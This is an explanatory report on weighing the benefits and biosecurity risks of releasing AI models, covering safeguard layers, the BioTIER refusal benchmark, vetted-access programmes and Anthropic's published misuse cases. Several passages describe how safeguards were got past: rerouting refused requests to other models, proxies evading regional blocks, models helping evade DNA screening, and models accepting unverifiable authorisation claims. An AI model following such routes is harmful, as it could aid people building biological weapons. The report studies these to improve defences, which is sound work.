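A developer deciding how to release a model needs to compare the extra benefit of a less restricted option with its extra risk, rather than weigh the model's total benefits against its total risks. For example, the developer might be choosing between public access with biology blocked and public access with biology allowed. If the blocked version already gives scientists most of what they need, allowing biology may add little benefit, however useful the model is overall.

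Anterola and colleagues multiply their risk estimate by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access to a model on its developer's own systems, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for published weights. They chose their values for illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones. But a developer using this method has to state how much safer it thinks a restricted release is.

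Restricting a model can also lead to deaths by delaying treatments. Suppose a less restricted model would bring forward by one month a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year. Keeping the restrictions would then mean 1,000 more deaths. If a year of the less restricted release adds an expected 0.01 attacks that would each kill 100,000 people, its expected loss is also 1,000 lives. With the lower rate of expert intent from the table, the expected loss falls to 10 lives and the release looks clearly worthwhile. But if a model that scientists can already use would bring the treatment forward by two weeks, only the other half of the month counts as a benefit of the less restricted release.

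### What the benefits amount to so far

The evidence for benefits has improved and now includes laboratory results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. The models ran specialised design software with almost no human help, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and the models succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets. One of those 14 was a protein from a deadly virus, so this skill could also be useful in biodefence.

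Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the setup, while Anthropic puts the usual figure at 10% to 15%. Against one target, 40% of one model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a public competition.

These comparisons are encouraging but rough, because the usual figure comes from a public database of other design projects and no expert team worked on the same 15 targets with the same computing power. Small proteins of this kind are also not yet a standard type of medicine.

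The test also provides rare evidence of how much a stronger model adds. When the models designed for many targets in one session, 26.7% of the designs from Mythos Preview worked, compared with 22.6% of those from Opus 4.8, a less restricted model that the public could use. With about 400 designs from each, chance could explain the difference. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on a target where Mythos Preview had failed. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but Anthropic did not run Opus 4.8 that way on the full set. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can help protein designers, but it does little to show that they need the most restricted models.

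In Anthropic's chemistry example, Opus 5 analysed raw data from two instruments to check a compound's identity and purity. It took 23 and 19 minutes and found a purity of 96.4%; the laboratory had measured 96.33%. This analysis typically takes a chemist half an hour to an hour per sample, although this laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements. The example covers a single routine sample. Since Opus 5 is already available to everyone, its success is no reason to loosen the restrictions on Fable 5.

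Biodefence could benefit too. Anterola and colleagues cite the Virtual Lab, an AI research system whose designs led to 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) that worked in laboratory tests against the virus that causes COVID-19. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists AI among its technology priorities and calls for investment in AI that can spot outbreaks, diagnose disease, develop treatments and trace the source of an attack. These are plans for what AI might do, and no one can yet say how many lives they would save.

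The benefits are easier to demonstrate than the risks, because scientists can test a new protein but not a new weapon. But there is no reliable estimate of how many lives would be saved or lost by releasing a model. Anthropic itself says that much of the delay in drug development comes from policy and practical bottlenecks, which better proteins would not remove.

### When other models already offer the same help

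Developers sometimes defend a release by pointing out that people can already get the same help elsewhere. This can be a good argument. If a rival's public model is just as capable, just as easy to use and no better protected, withholding a second model prevents very little.

But if five companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each release then has a marginal risk close to zero, even though the five together may have made attacks much more likely. Anthropic has called safety a collective action problem for this reason. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker rules, others come under pressure to match it, and they propose common minimum thresholds to reduce that pressure.

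The first company to release a new ability can't argue that rivals already offer it, and a company that releases it six months before its rivals is responsible for six months of added risk. The comparison also has to be with models that people can use for the same purpose. A rival model's high score on a biology test proves little if the model's safeguards block dangerous requests.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If would-be attackers can get equivalent help from a rival's model, so can scientists, and the new release adds little for them either. A company that counts only the risk its model adds beyond existing models can fairly count only the added benefit too.

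### The case that the evidence of risk is thin

In 2024, sceptics of the added risk had a strong case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public evidence on fears that language models would help people plan an attack and that biological models would help them design something harmful. An early study that found a danger had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI included one and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Biological models often performed poorly when scientists tried to use their predictions in drug research.

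Peppin and colleagues concluded that harm from AI in biology was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. They asked researchers to study the whole chain from an idea to an attack, instead of measuring only the information a model can provide.

Their review fairly summarized the few small studies then available, but later trials found large gains in experts' written plans and in laypeople's work at a computer. Language models can now run protein design tools well enough to produce designs that work in the laboratory, which weakens the argument that such tools are too unreliable to worry about. Brent and McKelvey have disputed the other main reason for reassurance, the belief that attackers would lack tacit knowledge.

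Sceptics have asked for research on the whole chain of steps leading to an attack, but little of it has been done. So claims that current models make an attack much more likely are extrapolations from plans and test scores.

Sceptics also question who shapes the debate. According to *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay by Second Thoughts, the people who understand these risks best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, and rarely write about them in public. This leaves the public debate largely to advocacy groups, which have an incentive to stress the worst cases. The debate may well be too alarming as a result, but outsiders can't easily check because they can't examine the practitioners' reasons for being calmer. AI companies have an incentive to play down the risks when they decide whether to sell a model.

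### The case for giving priority to rare catastrophes

Other people care more about the worst outcome than the most likely one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses earlier research on biological and chemical attacks, which found that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times less likely. Attacks that are ten times as deadly therefore add about three times as much to the expected deaths. If this pattern holds for attacks much larger than any so far, those attacks account for most of the expected deaths.

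On this view, a long record of small and failed attacks gives little reassurance. Even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster can justify giving up a good deal of convenience and some scientific progress.

The weak point is the assumption that the pattern continues. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend it to an attack that kills more than five billion people, and estimate that the chance of human extinction is roughly one in 700,000 a year. They rightly call this extrapolation naive, because it starts from attacks that were millions of times smaller. A virus that could kill billions might be impossible to make, or might require abilities that no attacker has.

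*Exaggerating the risks*, an essay criticizing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, makes a related complaint about natural pandemics. Ord gives a one in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the essay finds no meaningful argument for that number. Being unsure whether a risk is tiny doesn't justify any particular estimate of it.

Someone who rejects every estimate of the risk of human extinction can still think the added risk from a release is worth preventing. Righetti assumed that an epidemic that takes hold would kill about 2.5 million people. If a release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an epidemic each year, the expected loss is 2,500 lives a year.

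### The case that defenders gain more

Participants at the Livermore workshop generally felt that new technologies are a net gain for US defence against biological threats. Many noted that these technologies are already speeding up the development of vaccines and other treatments. A country that can detect an outbreak early and treat people quickly also gives attackers less reason to try, according to a RAND study described in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). The study treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, alongside controls on sensitive data and materials.

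Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can work openly, share results and use the best laboratories, while an attacker has to hide. Vaccines and outbreak detection also protect people from natural diseases, so they are useful even if nobody ever attacks.

But defenders may also be slower than attackers. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and AI speeds up only part of this. The workshop summary says that most of the technology for a strong defence exists but nobody has combined it into a working system. It also describes cuts to US biosecurity institutions. An AI model could therefore help both sides equally and still increase the danger for several years.

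A larger overall gain for defenders would not by itself justify giving everyone unrestricted access. A company can identify vaccine developers and public health agencies, and giving them a less restricted model would provide much of the defensive benefit without giving everyone else the same help. The argument for wider access is stronger where useful work comes from many small laboratories that a company would struggle to find and check.

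### Accidents by people who mean well

The formula for attacks does not cover people who mean no harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI is likely to lead more people to do advanced biology and to attempt more ambitious experiments. GovAI is especially worried about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that may handle dangerous materials without proper safety procedures.

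Experienced scientists can cause accidents too. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby describes researchers who use powerful prediction tools to study why a virus spreads so well or whether it could spread better. If no rules cover the next step, some of them may test the ideas in a laboratory.

To estimate the risk of accidents, we replace the share of users who intend harm with the share who take on more dangerous work because of the model. Suppose the model leads 1% of 100,000 expert users to each run one such experiment a year, and one in 100,000 of these experiments causes a serious outbreak. That adds 0.01 outbreaks a year, the same as the number of added attacks by experts in the first version of the worked example. These figures are also invented, and GovAI says laboratory accidents are frequent but usually have smaller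 consequences than deliberate attacks. Still, accidents could matter a great deal even if almost no biologist wants to hurt anyone.

Accidents and misuse require different precautions, because checking that a scientist is honest doesn't show that their laboratory is safe. GovAI recommends that developers require proof of good safety practice before giving anyone access to the riskiest biology skills. It also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, safety conditions for insurance and research funding, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop. These measures would also catch some misuse, because they would make work outside normal procedures easier to notice.

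### How research institutions weigh the same question

Universities and research funders weighed the benefits of research against the risk of misuse long before AI models could help with biology. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-stage review of dual-use research to projects that use AI. Reviewers first determine whether the work could be misused, then compare its risks with its benefits, and finally make a decision, which they revisit as the project develops.

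A good reviewer of a risky experiment asks whether a safer one would answer the same question. A developer should likewise ask whether a more restricted release would provide most of the benefit. Revisiting the decision later is also useful, because the model's abilities and the available alternatives change.

Releasing a model differs from approving a single experiment mainly because of scale. A review committee knows who will do an experiment, where, and what they hope to learn, and it can ask about their training and require changes to the plan. A company that releases a model to the public in effect approves an unknown number of projects at once, by people it has never met. Its estimate of the benefits is as vague as its estimate of the risk, because it doesn't know which of those projects will produce anything useful.

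Speed and independence are problems as well. Participants at the Livermore workshop thought existing oversight was designed for slower, more centralised science and was struggling to keep up. An AI company may release several versions of a model in a year. It also usually judges the risk itself, whereas a review committee can include people with no stake in the project.

Releasing a model is most like publishing research. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, distinguishes the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse of laboratory material from the risk that published information will help someone else cause harm. A model can also provide such information and, unlike a paper, can answer follow-up questions and help with mistakes. But researchers can't take back a published paper, while a company that keeps control of its model can monitor how people use it and tighten the restrictions.

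The research review works much better for vetted access than for public release. A laboratory that applies for a less restricted model can describe its project, staff and safety procedures, and the company can weigh the benefits and risks of that project.

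## How well do safeguards work when a dangerous request looks like ordinary research?

A company that releases a model to the public can't review every user's project, so its safeguards judge requests mainly by their content. This works well when someone openly asks for help with a weapon, but less well when the user is a competent scientist, who asks the same technical questions as a vaccine researcher and may be one.

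Developers combine several layers of protection. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists its own, including real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, access controls, threat investigations and security for the model's weights. DNA suppliers also check the orders they receive. Each layer can stop some dangerous work, but none can reliably establish what a skilled user intends.

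### What each layer detects and misses

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. In April 2026, SecureBio tested these refusals in two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the separate biology filters switched off. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, questioned the models for about 22 hours. The models usually discussed risky subjects in general terms and withheld the practical details.

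SecureBio thought the models' refusal to give some details probably limits how much they help beginners. An experienced scientist might not need those details, and could still use the models to choose a research direction or find out where a project was likely to get stuck. In some automated tests, the model also said it would not help and then supplied part of the solution, so a count of refusals can overstate how much a model withholds.

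A safety classifier is separate from the model, so it can catch a request that the model would have answered. It processes the text of an exchange but has no information about who is asking or where the work will happen. A developer can train it to recognise research that makes a virus more dangerous, but not to identify the intended use of the results.

Monitoring covers whole accounts over days or weeks, which can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. It can also link accounts that belong to the same group. But it usually happens after the model has helped, and it requires the company to have kept the conversations. A long series of professional questions also looks the same whether or not the research is harmless. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian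 science, and some could also have served harmful ends.

Human reviewers can use information from outside the conversation, such as what an institute is known for. But they are few and work slowly, so they can review only a small share of what the automated systems flag. They also depend on what the user chooses to reveal.

Protecting the weights stops someone from stealing the model and running it without the other safeguards, but it doesn't limit what a scientist with an account can do. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude this way between May and July 2026. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can help people achieve dangerous capabilities,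 including in biology, even if few of the exchanges concern biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and did not publish figures for biology, so it is hard to judge how much dangerous ability spreads through distillation.

### Synthesis screening as a backstop

Many projects need made-to-order DNA, so suppliers can stop a dangerous project by checking what a customer orders and who the customer is. This check, called synthesis screening, can work even if every safeguard at the AI company has failed. It works the same way whether the customer used a well-protected model, a stolen one or none at all.

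A competent scientist may still get past screening, because a customer at a recognised laboratory with a plausible reason for the order looks much like a legitimate customer. Screening also has no effect on people who already have the material. In one of the cases Anthropic published in September, the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

AI could also weaken the screening of orders for genetic sequences, which is meant to back up the models' own safeguards. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at several universities warn that current models can design sequences that evade screening software. SecureBio now tests language models for a related ability, evading commercial screening software. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without any biology safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The test leaves out the checks that suppliers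 make on their customers, so these scores do not measure how often a real order would succeed. They do show that the two protections are not fully independent, because a model whose safeguards fail may also help someone evade screening.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, of which ten are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about ten dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 1,000 is dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any accurate test for something very rare, because even a small error rate across so many harmless cases produces more false alarms than correct detections.

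This limits how a company can reasonably respond when a classifier flags a request. Banning every flagged user would punish about 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. Reviewing every flagged request would take 100 staff if each could read 100 requests a day. Passing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, is mild enough to use even when it affects thousands of innocent people.

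The developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs of danger before the classifier blocks a request. Suppose it then flags only 0.1% of harmless requests but catches only 80% of dangerous ones. The number of harmless requests blocked falls from 10,000 to 1,000, but two dangerous requests get through where almost none did before. The original setting therefore blocks more than 4,000 additional harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be worthwhile if a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, but not if the user could have found the answer in a textbook.

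Developers who worry most about missing dangerous requests add a safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic explained, when describing its cybersecurity classifiers, that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers will still catch a dangerous request that looks somewhat safer than it is. The company gave Fable 5 a larger margin than its earlier models, and narrowed the biology margin in August 2026.

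A classifier with a safety margin also flags harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which mostly affects people whose honest work lies close to the boundary, such as virologists. This also makes it harder to treat repeated flags as evidence of misuse, because an honest virologist might set off the classifier with most of 20 requests, just as a dishonest one would. If false alarms were random and occurred on 1% of harmless requests, only about one innocent user in 1,000 would have three or more flags in 20 requests, and three flags would be a useful warning.

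### BioTIER's test of 52 models

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that measures only how often it refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark, built at SecureBio, that measures both how often a model answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 requests, which fall into three categories. Each request was included only after three rounds of review and agreement among the reviewers.

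| Category | Requests | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers, but not the general public |
| Related biology: harmless questions, including some about sensitive subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers sent every request ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A model that anyone can use should refuse requests in the first two categories. The least cautious model refused 5.6% of these requests, and the most cautious, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%.

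The overcautious models mostly refused questions close to the boundary, such as general ones about a risky subject. Anthropic's models also refused more conceptual questions than other companies' models. This pattern fits the purpose of a safety margin, and it makes the low score a poor guide to how often a typical student or patient would be refused.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. The best evidence is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests in its first test and 73.5% when the researchers repeated it in July, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. However, every model that refused more than 90% of the dangerous requests also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones. Developers can apparently turn weak safeguards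 into fairly good ones without blocking many more harmless requests, but so far they have not reached the highest refusal rates without blocking a substantial share of them.

Safeguards can also weaken without a new model being announced. Over the same few weeks, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and that of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. Refusal rates measured at release may therefore be out of date within two months.

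Even the four most cautious models did poorly on one topic, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons. For each of these models, that topic accounted for over 40% of the dangerous requests it answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request about the topic. A model can therefore score well on average and still offer almost no protection on a particular subject.

Any one company's safeguards also achieve less when other companies' models answer requests that its own models refuse. The least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests in most of its attempts, and all 52 models consistently refused only ten. However, BioTIER counts any substantial answer as a failure to refuse, even if it is wrong, and a weak model that answers everything may give a scientist little useful help. Permissive models matter more as they become more capable, and the best model with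 published weights refused only 47.1% of the dangerous requests.

BioTIER is least informative about how well safeguards work when the user is a competent scientist. Its requests are single questions in English, and the researchers did not test longer conversations or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. More importantly, the right response to a dual-use request depends on who is asking. A model that refuses all 149 dual-use requests gets a perfect score in that category, but would be of little use to the verified researchers who, according to Marshall and colleagues, should have the answers.

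Developers have begun to include the test in their own reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model a score of 64.6% on the dangerous requests, second among the 13 models compared, and 97.2% on the harmless ones. It also cautions that a high refusal rate does not show what is lost when a model refuses legitimate biology requests.

### How much did safeguards obstruct real users?

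People usually keep trying after one refusal, so studies that follow them over a longer period are also useful. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, says in its summary that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers" from the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers used language models and other automated methods to analyse what participants had written about their work, so someone who never mentioned the safeguards would count as having had no difficulty, whether or not they had any.

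The safeguards may not have been meant to block the study's tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight benchmarks, deliberately leaves out openly hazardous material. Participants also used models from the first half of 2025, most of which lacked the stricter protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 arrived halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

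The study shows that laypeople could easily get a lot of dual-use help from the models of the time. A trained biologist, who knows the field's language and has an obvious reason to ask, would probably have had even less difficulty. The study doesn't show how today's stricter classifiers would have affected either group.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models could answer dangerous questions with plausible but false information, because users who are refused know to look elsewhere. This is risky because dangerous requests are rare. If only one flagged request in 1,000 is dangerous, the other 999 false answers go to honest people, some of whom will act on them in a laboratory or clinic. Scientists who knew about the policy would also have reason to distrust every answer.

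### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra one layer at a time

A model with several layers of protection can pass a test even when one layer has failed. This happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the failure was found only when SecureBio tested the model with its biology classifiers switched off, before its release in November 2026.

On the test of evading DNA screening, the versions with full safeguards refused every request. An early version without the classifiers refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every request when tested the same way. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio considered this only partial protection, because the same advice could apply to dangerous material. It reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 October, and the updated version it received on 6 November refused every request even without the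 classifiers.

The model's low refusal rate mattered even though the classifiers would have compensated for it. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in 20, and the model refuses 95% of those it misses. The model then answers only one dangerous request in 400. If it refuses just 2.1% of the missed requests, it answers almost one in 20. A second layer probably helps less than this invented example suggests, because a request that looks enough like ordinary research may get past both.

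Developers also sometimes switch off the classifiers for vetted scientists. The model's own refusals are then the main automatic protection left, and these scientists are the users most able to act on its answers.

This is a good argument for independent testing before release. A member of the public who tried the finished product would have seen only refusals. Finding the weakness required a version that only OpenAI could provide, and results from earlier models to show that something had changed. SecureBio reported the weakness 18 days before the public release, which also gave OpenAI time to correct it.

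OpenAI might have found the problem on its own. A perfect score on one test doesn't show that the correction works for other dangerous requests, especially since OpenAI knew which test had exposed the weakness. A second test that OpenAI had not seen would give better evidence of whether the correction works more broadly.

### Five cases involving working scientists

Benchmarks use invented requests, but the five cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved real research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

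| Research | What the classifiers did | Possible or stated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to study changes that help a virus spread and escape immunity | Blocked the requests | Better vaccines and treatments |
| Experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Earlier warning of a natural pandemic strain |
| A grant application on how a family of viruses disables immune defences | Let it through | Understanding how to weaken such viruses |
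| A catalogue of venom molecules, and software to improve them | Let most of it through | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | Mostly medical uses |

Anthropic's classifiers fully blocked the initial requests in only the first of the five cases, though the company eventually banned the accounts it found. News coverage gave the impression that the safeguards had stopped all five. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) refers to "five concerning chats" that the company blocked, and the headline of Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is similar.

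Even in that case, blocking the request did not end the research. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers routed requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' models. After the first bans, Claude helped edit documents about the same research. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

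In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused only 28% and 41% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design, and sees this as evidence that its strongest safeguards work. That is a fair reading as long as the weaker models remain weak, but a company that keeps improving them will have to extend the stricter safeguards to them.

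The last three cases show a limit that better classifiers would not remove. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier did not fire because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although someone who knows which genes to change to weaken it also knows which ones to preserve. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new molecules. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm.

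### What the cases show about intent

Anthropic does not claim to know what any of the five groups wanted. In the first case, the link to a military institute had worried its investigators, but Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that it did not know whether the scientists meant the research for a weapon. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports, which could be a sign of a secret weapons project or of ordinary caution about unpublished work.

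The company banned the accounts in the fourth and fifth cases for using Claude from unsupported countries, so it did not need to settle the question. A scientist doing the same research in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

Some outside readers drew firmer conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before publication, told the *New York Times* that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

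Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought the evidence could not support such a claim. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A link to the military is not proof either, since the US military pays for research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Researchers who hide their location might be part of a secret programme, but they might just as easily want the best available tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, also said the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

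Koblentz's caution seems right, given what Anthropic has published. The company reasonably withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, because identifying them could expose them to harm, but this prevents outsiders from checking its suspicions. The report is better evidence that skilled scientists with state support want these models and will go to some trouble to get access than it is of any weapons programme.

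Other critics focused less on these five groups than on the fact that Anthropic had acted voluntarily. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited the company with catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out that no US policy requires developers to look for such risks. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress, making a similar complaint about "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

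To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would examine the scientist's publications, the institution and its connections, the source of the money and other evidence about the country's activities. Very little of this appears in a conversation with a model, and users can leave out anything they want to hide. A more accurate classifier would not supply this information, so a company would have to ask for it before giving someone access.

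## How are scientists vetted for less restricted models?

Trusted access depends on vetting applicants before they can use the model. A company can check who they are, where they work, what they need the model for and how safe their laboratory is, none of which appears in a request to the model.

Trusted access makes most sense when a model helps experts a great deal. If the model mainly helped beginners, a developer could block dangerous topics for everyone, and trained biologists would lose little because they would already know most of the answers. When experts gain a lot, the developer can keep the block for the public and lift it for some experts, who lose the most from it.

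Anthropic faces the same problem in cybersecurity, where a skill that helps a security team repair a software flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. As Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals can apply for versions that block less. A user's purpose is probably harder to check in biology. A security team can often prove that it owns the system it wants to test, or has the owner's permission. A virologist can show a grant or an approved project, but someone could still use the results to cause harm later.

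### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic built its access programme for biologists in stages, and the US government was involved from early on. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was working with the government on the first release, to cybersecurity users, and promised a broader programme soon. After the export-control directive interrupted access, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the government approved, so officials had a direct say in whether anyone could use the model.

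By 27 August, Anthropic was setting up a biology programme with the government and had enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). Other users continued to use Opus models for restricted biology. A few days later, when Anthropic released version 5.1, the trade publication R&D World described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only and reported that selected US organisations had begun to get access.

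The invitation-only description is out of date. On its page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invites life-science researchers to apply. This is an improvement, because scientists who know nobody at the company can now ask for access. But Anthropic also describes the model's users as vetted organisations, so a researcher probably still needs an employer's backing.

Approved scientists still face some restrictions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Mythos version's remaining safeguards as designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, which can be a problem for a drug company that doesn't want its unpublished work on someone else's servers. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is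 ready, some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data may keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

The cybersecurity programme also has three levels of access, and teams apply for the one that suits their work. Similar levels would be useful in biology. A chemist who designs painkillers may need help with toxins but doesn't need to know how a virus spreads between mammals. If the chemist turns out to be dishonest, narrow access limits the damage. BioTIER's category of topics that almost nobody should get help with could serve as the upper limit.

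### OpenAI's programme and how the two compare

OpenAI starts by vetting the institution. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of difficulty for some researchers with good purposes. Before granting access, it considers the institution's governance and safety practices, including its biosafety and security controls.

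Checking biosafety also helps prevent accidents. OpenAI's criteria come close to the proof of good safety practice that GovAI recommends for the riskiest biology skills.

Anthropic also runs a free-credit programme for scientists, which people could easily confuse with trusted access. It looks at applicants' credentials and research affiliations, and screens their projects for biosecurity, but the credits pay only for models that are already public.

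| Programme | Who can apply or take part | What they get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers, through vetted organisations | Mythos models with fewer limits on biology | Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days by default |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals, at three levels | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer limits on cybersecurity | The same default, with an exception for some existing customers |
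| OpenAI, special access for life science | Select institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | OpenAI considers governance, biosafety and security |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Researchers at universities and nonprofits | Free credits for public models | Anthropic screens projects for biosecurity |

### Credentials are evidence of skill, not of intent

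A doctorate, a university post and a list of publications are good evidence that someone is a competent biologist, but weak evidence that the person is harmless. A company that admits only accomplished scientists is also choosing the people who could do the most damage if they were dishonest.

The researcher who probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks had legitimate access to anthrax at a government laboratory and would have passed almost any credential check. Background checks can find a criminal record or a false identity, but they can't reliably predict what someone with a clean record will do years later.

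Employers can make up for some of this. They see how a scientist behaves at work, know which experiments a safety committee has approved, and may notice when materials go missing. An institution that could lose access for its whole staff has a reason to supervise them. But approving a whole organisation may give access to people the AI company has never checked. Anthropic had this problem when it left outside vendors to vet the contractors who tested its models.

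Checking with a scientist's employer doesn't help if the employer is running the weapons programme. Several of the scientists in the cases Anthropic published in September had state support. Their institutes could have truthfully confirmed that they worked there and that the project was official. To judge such an application, a company needs to know what else the institute does, which governments usually know more about. This is a good reason to involve a government in vetting, although its judgement will also reflect its foreign policy.

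Some applicants will lie about who or where they are. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that got around regional blocks by using US proxies, which make internet traffic appear to come from the United States. Because a user's apparent location can be faked, a company has to check identity documents and confirm the applicant's job with the employer. It also has to protect the login after approval, since anyone who takes over a vetted scientist's account gets the scientist's permissions.

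The company also has to do this checking outside the conversation, because a model can't confirm what a user tells it. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. If a scientist approved for cancer research tells the model that the company has also cleared a virology project, the model may accept the claim. Permissions are safer in the account settings, where the user can't change them through the conversation.

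### How much does vetting reduce the risk?

A programme that checks intent poorly can still be much safer than public release, because it admits so few people. In the worked example of added attacks, giving the model to all 100,000 experts added 0.01 attacks. If a company admits only 1,000 of them and its checks reveal nothing about intent, the added attacks fall to 0.0001. If the checks instead catch half of the would-be attackers, they fall to 0.00005.

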